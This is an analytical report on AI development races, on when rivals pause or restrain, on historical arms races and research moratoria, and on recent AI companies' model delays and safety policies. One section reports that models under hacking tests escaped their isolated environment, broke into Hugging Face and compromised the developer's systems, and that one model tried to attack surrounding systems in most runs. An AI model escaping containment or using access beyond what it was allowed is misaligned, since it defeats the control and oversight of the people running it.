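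Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, a slight advantage nearly decides the race. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses when C is above | Pause even if the rival races when C is above |
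|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C is below the lower value, both states race. Between the two values, the game is a stag hunt, so each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Above the higher value, both pause even without trust. Uncertainty favors restraint because it reduces what a state gains by racing. Racing against an equally capable rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2.

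An unequal race can also lead to what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, in which the leader pauses even though the laggard races. If the leader would win 88% of the time on equal terms, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Racing can raise the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but the leader is still likely to win and has little reason to add to the danger. Pausing is then rational for the leader, though the laggard's racing remains dangerous.

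The low values of C in the table depend on the model's assumption that even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely. A moratorium that stopped the work entirely would be less attractive. If it left both states with nothing, and a state that broke it were certain to win everything, C would have to exceed 5.7 before either state preferred to keep it. The LessWrong post's formula gives the same figure for a 15% risk.

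Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see the potential harm as great. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but it does not show how governments weigh a catastrophe against victory.

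### More than two developers

Each of these models has two players, and economists disagree about what happens when there are more. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyzes a contest in which looser restrictions make a technology both more powerful and more dangerous. The least restrained player determines the risk for everyone. A more careful player faces the same risk with a smaller chance of winning, so it loosens its restrictions to match the least restrained player's. All players end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the player that most wants to win.

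Polborn finds that the risk of catastrophe is usually highest with two players. In one example, the most eager player considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, and the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7% with two players, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. The risk falls because a slightly more powerful system is less likely to beat every rival when there are many, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the player that causes it. If small advantages count for much more, the figures rise to 42%, 32% and 21%. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins.

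A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of having more firms. It assumes that firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger part of them on speed, and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as Tan's players do. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago article about the paper, competitors should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously.

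The two results differ because restrictions in Polborn's earlier model only reduce power in the contest, while safety work in the later model uses up money and staff. Real safety work requires both, so the later model is probably closer to the situation of AI companies.

More developers also make it harder to trust that everyone will stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on how far firms go also holds for more than two firms, if each can see the others stop and all are known to be reasonable. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being reasonable, the chance that all are reasonable is 66% with four rivals and 39% with nine.

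### Different views of the risk

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the disaster rate, but real developers do not. In the square-root example, suppose one firm believes the rate is 0.025 instead of 0.05. If its more worried rival stops at 20, the optimistic firm continues alone to about 35. If the rival keeps up, the optimistic firm may continue to 40. By the worried firm's estimate, the chance of disaster is then between 82% and 86%, compared with 63% if both had stopped at 20.

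The worried company can therefore do little by setting an example, although it might achieve a good deal by changing its rival's mind. Their disagreement about the danger has much the same effect as low trust, but requires a different remedy. An inspector can confirm that a company has stopped training a model, but cannot make a company that sees little danger want to stop. Evidence about the danger, such as the results of a test that both companies accept, might persuade it.

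### Learning during the pause

None of the models of joint restraint in this section includes learning whether the technology is dangerous, which is what makes waiting attractive. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms know the disaster rate from the beginning and can never restart. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves on a fixed schedule whatever the firms do. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once.

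Learning could make a joint pause either more valuable or less stable. Suppose the two firms in the square-root example have stopped at 20 but can restart. If they then learn from research that the disaster rate is 0.04, both will want to continue to 25, and the pause will end. If they learn that the rate is 0.1, they should have stopped in a tie at 10 or earlier, but they have already taken the extra risk. Pausing before 20 would have been more useful, because bad news could still have changed their plans.

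When research is private, one firm may learn that the technology is safer than expected and resume work. The other firm cannot tell whether its rival has made a discovery or broken the agreement, and may resume as well. Sharing research would reduce this danger, because both firms would learn at the same time whether there was a good reason to continue.

Slowing the frontier will also slow the advance of the safety threshold if researchers need more advanced systems to make progress on safety, as Bostrom expects. In the pacing example, both firms prefer joint pacing when the disaster rate is 15% and safety advances at half of full speed. If safety advanced at only a fifth of full speed under pacing, the lower cutoff for the disaster rate would rise to 16%, and the firms would go back to racing.

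## The historical record of weapons races and research pauses

The players in the models know they have a rival, but governments in past weapons races were often much less sure, and some hurried to beat opponents who had already given up. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argued in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that this has happened often enough to worry people who work on AI. He fears that well-meaning experts will back a crash program to build AGI because a dangerous opponent seems to have a 10% chance of building it first, and that the opponent will turn out not to have been racing.

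Whether hurrying was a mistake depends on how close the rival was, what the decision-makers could have known, and what they would have lost by waiting.

### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. But German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, and in August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Roosevelt approved a bomb program in October 1941. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US national income.

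Germany decided against a major effort to build an atomic bomb in June 1942. According to Belfield, German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Allies did not know about the decision and kept racing to build a bomb first for more than two years after the German program had largely stopped.

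Their fear was reasonable when they started. In the worked example, if the fallback were worth −1,000 instead of −40, waiting would be better only if the option had a better than 96% chance of surviving. Hitler with the only atomic bombs in the world could easily count as a loss of that size, so even a small chance of it could justify the project. (The example is slightly too favorable to acting, because an American bomb might have deterred Germany from using its own but would not have stopped Germany from building one.)

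In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that the German bomb project was small and far from producing a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, heard from a British colleague that there was no German program to deter. He was the only scientist to resign from the project for that reason, and officials pressed him to keep the reason secret.

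Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. By then the Manhattan Project had other purposes, and hardly anyone who could still have stopped it wanted to. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would end the war with Japan. Seventy scientists signed a petition asking the government to use the bomb only after Japan had refused to surrender, but the petition never reached President Truman.

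Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That may be an overestimate, since Britain had started a serious program before the United States did. But Stalin began a crash program only in August 1945, the month the United States bombed Hiroshima, as the historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Americans had feared a race with Germany, and they probably helped to start one with the Soviet Union.

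### International control before the Soviet bomb

For the next four years only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials hoped to prevent an arms race by giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how a group including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, designed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

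Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, made the plan tougher and presented it in June 1946. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment," and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union would have to accept a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking them to reveal both before it decided whether to continue with the plan.

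Five days later the Soviet Union proposed roughly the reverse, that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months and that the veto stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect.

A central atomic authority was probably never achievable, although *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says the Soviet test of August 1949 effectively ended the chance to create one. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because several obstacles could each have caused it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to bomb, which the Soviets would not accept. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the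 larger Soviet army. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

That November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But Holloway warns that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

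A quicker or better-prepared American proposal would therefore probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength. Belfield speculates that control would have had a better chance if nobody had built the bomb until after Stalin died in 1953. If he is right, slower work on the bomb would have improved the chances of an agreement more than faster diplomacy.

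American officials also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last, and those who believed they had plenty of time saw less reason to make concessions. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets lacked the uranium and the industry for a bomb, and one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Most atomic scientists had expected it to last four or five years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, as Herbert York, a former director of a US weapons laboratory, notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975).

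Several American generals who foresaw the end of the nuclear monopoly wanted to use force before the Soviets had a bomb, and for a while even the philosopher Bertrand Russell favored threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the decision not to attack partly to public exhaustion with war and to the likely consequences, including millions of Soviet deaths and a Soviet invasion of Europe. Misplaced confidence in the American lead probably also contributed. The advocates of attack were right that the option would soon expire, but they argued for a certain catastrophe to prevent a later war that they thought inevitable and that never happened.

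### Whether to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test prompted a secret debate in Washington about the hydrogen bomb, or "Super," which could be about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer, advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. It met that October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super.

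The members gave a determined program a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They also warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, so the government would have learned little about the weapon by waiting. They hoped for a change in politics instead.

In 1949, six of the eight advisers who reported to the US Atomic Energy Commission on the hydrogen bomb wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build it, partly as an example to other countries. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the country could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors.

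Neither proposal depended on Soviet goodwill. The majority argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from starting their own, and that if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The committee also recommended improving atomic weapons, studying how to produce more bomb material, and continuing work on "boosting," which uses a little hydrogen fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. These measures would have made the fallback less dangerous and given the United States a head start if it later decided to build a hydrogen bomb.

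Supporters of the bomb, led by the physicist Edward Teller, replied that the Soviets would build one sooner or later, and that holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best. Truman sided with them in January 1950. The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, with a yield of 10 megatons. A Soviet test in August 1953 used some hydrogen fuel but yielded only a few hundred kilotons, probably less than an atomic bomb the United States had tested the year before. The Soviets did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955.

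York used this chronology to work out what would have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviets had not. He assumed that the Soviet test of 1953 would have set off an American crash program, with better computers and more experimental data than in 1950.

| Case | First US hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Actual history | November 1952 | November 1955 |
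| Restraint, York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Restraint, York's worst plausible case | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have succeeded within months of each other. Turning a prototype into a sizable arsenal usually takes several years, and the United States had more factories. York concludes that restraint would have carried little risk. He thinks it had less than an even chance of leading to an agreement between Eisenhower and Khrushchev, but he argues that the benefit would have been large enough to justify trying.

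York's most probable case is the weaker part of his argument. He thought the Soviets would have taken longer without the American test of 1952, which proved that a much better design existed and left fallout they could analyze. Soviet physicists later said they had obtained no useful analysis of that fallout. York also knew how the race had ended, while officials in 1949 had just been surprised by one Soviet bomb and had reason to fear another surprise. The committee's majority had thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but the Soviets built one in six.

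The Soviets would probably not have matched American restraint. Both countries began high-priority programs at about the same time, and Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness. But York already assumed in his worst case that the Soviets would ignore a pause, so the United States could probably have waited safely even against a real rival.

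### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A panel of experts warned President Eisenhower in November that the United States was falling behind. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, recalled that he and a colleague did not join its generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it.

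According to Ellsberg, the Air Force and the CIA expected in 1958 that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs by 1961. During the 1960 election campaign, newspapers reported that the Soviets already had hundreds of launchers and the United States had none, as a US intelligence official recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. The table compares the figures in a 1961 CIA briefing with those in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the intelligence agencies' joint estimate from that September.

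| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, earlier forecast | 200 |
| Army and Navy, earlier forecast | 50 |
| CIA, revised view | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September | about 50 |

Even the upper figure in the joint estimate gave the Soviets fewer missiles than the Americans. Ellsberg remembered the new figure as exactly four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones, and Belfield repeats this, but the estimate does not support such a neat contrast.

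The evidence came largely from new reconnaissance satellites. The agencies concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to concentrate on a better model. This was closer to a postponement than to a decision against a build-up, as Belfield describes it. The agencies still believed that the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBMs within a few years, and expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The Soviets also already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. These posed a serious threat to American allies, although the alarm had been about ICBMs.

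President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, sped up missile programs in early 1961 and did not reverse that decision when the new estimate arrived. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. Belfield suggests that the scare brought the missile build-up forward by about five years.

Waiting for the satellites would have been safer than it seemed in 1957, partly because the United States had a cheaper way to protect itself. The Air Force was already keeping more of its bombers ready to take off at short notice, which made a surprise attack less likely to succeed. It could easily have stopped doing this if the Soviet missiles had failed to appear.

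### A pause that biologists kept

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms together and grow it in bacteria. Some worried about creating new diseases. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

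Scientists competing for the same discoveries observed the moratorium for seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous ones. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules for the scientists it paid.

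The pause gave biologists time to agree on precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, but they learned little during it about how dangerous the experiments were. Most of the reassuring evidence came afterwards, from experiments carried out under those precautions, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years.

Each scientist gave up little by observing the moratorium. It covered only a small part of their work, and they knew that a conference would soon reconsider it. Because their competitors also stopped, they lost a few months but did not fall behind. Nobody yet had a product to sell, and few laboratories could do the experiments. Those that could depended on public funders and journals, which made it hard to benefit from cheating.

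Restraint became harder once there was money to be made. In 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved carrier DNA. Berg came to think that scientists must agree on restraint early, because it is too late once companies dominate a field.

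The moratorium also did not restrain secret military work. Belfield recounts that the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons program in history, at least partly because it assumed the United States would cheat. President Nixon had actually shut down the American program.

### Mistaken races and real rivals

Belfield's other examples include the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviets to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93. He suspects such errors are common because armed forces can win larger budgets by stressing the threat. The missile estimates fit this explanation, since the Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest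 figures.

Readers of Belfield's essay raised two objections. One thought he was judging with hindsight, because a government that cannot see what its enemy is doing has to consider what would happen if its worst fears were true. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written that the atomic scientists were arguably right to start their work. Another pointed out that he had mentioned cases of the opposite mistake, underestimating a rival, without letting them affect his conclusions. One such case was an American estimate that the Soviets would need ten years to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake is more common.

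The second objection seems right. Americans overestimated the German bomb project and the Soviet missile force, but many of them underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviet hydrogen bomb program was real. These cases give a reason to check claims that a rival is close, but no general reason to disbelieve them. Belfield suggests ways to check such claims about AI, such as looking for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing and tracking large computing centers and government spending.

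His strongest evidence may be what happened after people learned the truth. The Allies learned of the German decision more than two years late, and the Americans learned of the Soviet one about three years late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop when they see a rival stop, but neither discovery ended the American program. By then the Manhattan Project was directed at a new enemy, and the missile program had budgets, contractors and a president who had promised to close the gap. A government that starts a crash program because of a rival would do well to decide at the outset what evidence about that rival would end it.

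People chose these episodes because they are dramatic and well documented, so nobody can use them to calculate how often races are mistaken or pauses hold. But a single example can disprove a sweeping claim. The 1974 moratorium shows that competitors sometimes wait for each other, and the hydrogen bomb suggests that a country can sometimes hold back at little risk even when its rival does not.

Applying either lesson to AI requires some care. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, that more groups can enter the field, and that AI projects are harder to monitor from outside than nuclear tests or missile sites. AI companies also have products to sell, unlike the biologists of 1974.

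They also mention that a country sure it can strike back after an attack gains little from more nuclear weapons, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. In 1949 the United States could risk coming second to the hydrogen bomb because its atomic bombs would still have deterred an attack. A developer or state that falls behind in AI may have nothing comparable to rely on, especially if the winner takes nearly everything, as Tan assumes. If the leaders' advantage turns out to be small or brief, the case for waiting is closer to the one Oppenheimer's committee made.

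## What happened when AI developers delayed or restricted a model

AI companies have sometimes held back a model because they feared what it could do. Three well-documented cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and OpenAI's Astra in August 2026. In each case the company itself chose to delay the model and decided when to end the delay.

### GPT-2 and a release in stages

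In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5.

Other researchers caught up in less than nine months. On August 20, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published one. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and argued that many others could do the same. The option to keep such a model from the public had lasted about six months. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted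 to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

While OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, it and its partners learned more about the risks of releasing it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly higher than the 6.72 for the version released in August. Another group found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, but did not consider it reliable enough to use alone.

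In November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2 so far, which suggests that publishing the full model in February would have done little harm. The delay let OpenAI practice for a more dangerous model with little lost. Other researchers replicated GPT-2 before the full release, which showed how little time the developer of a more dangerous model might have before others built it too.

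### Claude Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Because the model was unusually good at hacking, Anthropic offered it to only about 40 major technology companies, according to AFP (2026). Under Project Glasswing, these companies would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar one.

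Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on what followed. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that Mythos and other leading models had done a year's worth of simulated attacks in under three weeks.

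Mythos's own contribution is harder to judge. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on searching. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned.

The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a weakness into a working attack. Scores had followed a fairly linear trend since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also reported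 a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Anthropic's restriction allowed time to learn and also reduced the damage a rival's arrival would do. Once a company fixes a flaw, attackers cannot exploit it with any model, including a rival's. In the worked example's terms, the program improved the fallback value. A vulnerability count does not measure this improvement very well, since many users take months to install a fix.

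A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI, its nearest rival, said that it too would release its latest cybersecurity model only to selected partners, AFP reported. GPT-5.5 later matched an early internal version of Mythos Preview on a range of tests, but the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

OpenAI had probably caught up by August, when it tested Astra. Astra eventually scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks Epoch AI had described in June as still hard enough to separate the best models. OpenAI worried that Astra's training might have included some of the answers, but Astra also did far better than its predecessor on 20 newer flaws. The lead therefore seems to have lasted about four months, less than Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range.

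On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public without waiting for a rival to force the decision. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. An Anthropic executive called the launch "deliberately more conservative," according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

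### Astra and the partial pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

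Astra was not involved, but on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help.

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work for different lengths of time. The table draws on that announcement and two later ones, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Reinforcement learning, which appears in several rows, trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.

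| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use internet tools | Immediately after the break-in | Case by case, under tighter controls |
| Reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release | After the break-in | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | After the break-in | August 28 |
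| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | August 7 | As each project met the rules |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | During the same period | Still on hold on September 1 |

Unlike the delay of GPT-2, these pauses affected development as well as release. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its new monitoring also used extra computing power, roughly a fifth of the amount used by what it monitored.

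On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and taken control of the computer underneath. In a test OpenAI based on the Hugging Face break-in, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In another set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

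Bostrom expected safety work to go especially quickly in the first weeks after a powerful system exists. The Astra delay gives his view some support, because researchers could test the actual model and compare it with its predecessor. But much of the work was ordinary security, such as isolating networks and monitoring more training runs, which OpenAI could have done before it had Astra. If it had, it might have needed a shorter pause.

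OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, and initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had never announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. The delay left little unmet demand for rivals to serve, since Anthropic had been offering Fable 5 since June.

The slowdown also tested OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new rules. This may be consistent with the framework's wording, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it on August 18, according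 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's rule about pausing used to be stricter. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out safety measures for each level of AI capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage that required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the measures were not ready in time. The 2024 version made the tests and safeguards more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

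Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same." Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment because it expected to face such rivals, not because a pause had harmed it.

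In the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

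Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. Judging by the models of racing, restraint seems hardest in that situation, and a catastrophe may also be most likely. In an April update, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it now says in the policy that it would strongly consider doing so. This preserves its option to wait but doesn't assure rivals that it will.

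People close to the debate disagree about how much changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, notes that earlier versions warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that the old policy read as unconditional, and that employees had never described it as depending on rivals. Karnofsky's point about the wording is fair, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would have cared whether Anthropic would really stop, and a commitment that the company could withdraw when it became a disadvantage was never strong evidence of that.

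The other companies' clauses concern how strong their safeguards must be and do not promise a pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer."

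Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, says that some precautions will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider other public models. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, the framework says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low." That passage does not include OpenAI's requirements to announce the change and to stay safer than the rival.

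Google's reasoning is sound for a single release, but if several companies follow it, one careless release gives all of them a reason to relax their restrictions. The result could resemble Polborn's model, in which careful players loosen their restrictions to match the least careful one. OpenAI's clause limits this by keeping its safeguards a little above the lowest level, though they may still not be very strong.

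Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, finds it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they are unsure about their competitors. Astra is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI slowed down without any promise from a rival. But the slowdown lasted only weeks and followed an embarrassing break-in that gave OpenAI its own reasons to fix its security.

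### How long a leader can wait alone

The time followers have taken to match a leading model's scores gives one estimate of how long a leading developer can wait alone. Epoch AI measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks, so it can compare models tested on different ones.

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. An estimate from October 2025 put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, about three months behind the best models of any kind. These estimates are hard to reconcile because many of the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the size of the lag depends on how one matches the models. Both estimates predate Mythos and Astra.

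The measured leads were long enough for the delays that companies chose. In the worked example with a reckless rival, waiting is better than acting if the survival probability, q, is above about 0.56. If a developer needs nine weeks on average, the length of Anthropic's delay, and its lead lasts seven months on average, q is about 0.77. Even with a three-month lead, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for Mythos, q is 0.59 and waiting is still slightly better. But if the work takes six months and the lead is seven, q falls to 0.54 and acting is slightly better.

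A lead of this size can therefore give a developer enough time for a round of testing and repairs, but probably not for a research program that takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose tasks they could finish in the time available. Neither waited to find out whether superintelligence would be good for humanity, or even to determine fully whether its own models were safe.

The relevant lag also depends on what the company fears. A company that mainly fears one careless rival should measure its lead over that rival, which may be longer than its lead over the nearest one. If it fears criminals, what matters most is when they can get a comparable model without safeguards, perhaps by downloading it. Some of the relevant abilities may already be widely available. Epoch AI notes that the startup AISLE claims even small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to show what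 Mythos could do. Recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but AISLE's claim suggests that restricting Mythos did less to keep attackers from finding flaws than to keep them from exploiting them.

Delaying a release can also change how far behind competitors are. They often learn from a released model by studying its answers or training their own models on them, so withholding it may slow them down. But announcing that the model exists may encourage them. This effect is probably weaker for advances in hacking, where everyone expected progress, than for a surprising new method.

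### What public releases conceal

All these estimates use models that outsiders can test, but companies usually have stronger ones in development. On September 8, five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. An estimate of OpenAI's lead based on Astra would therefore have been too low.

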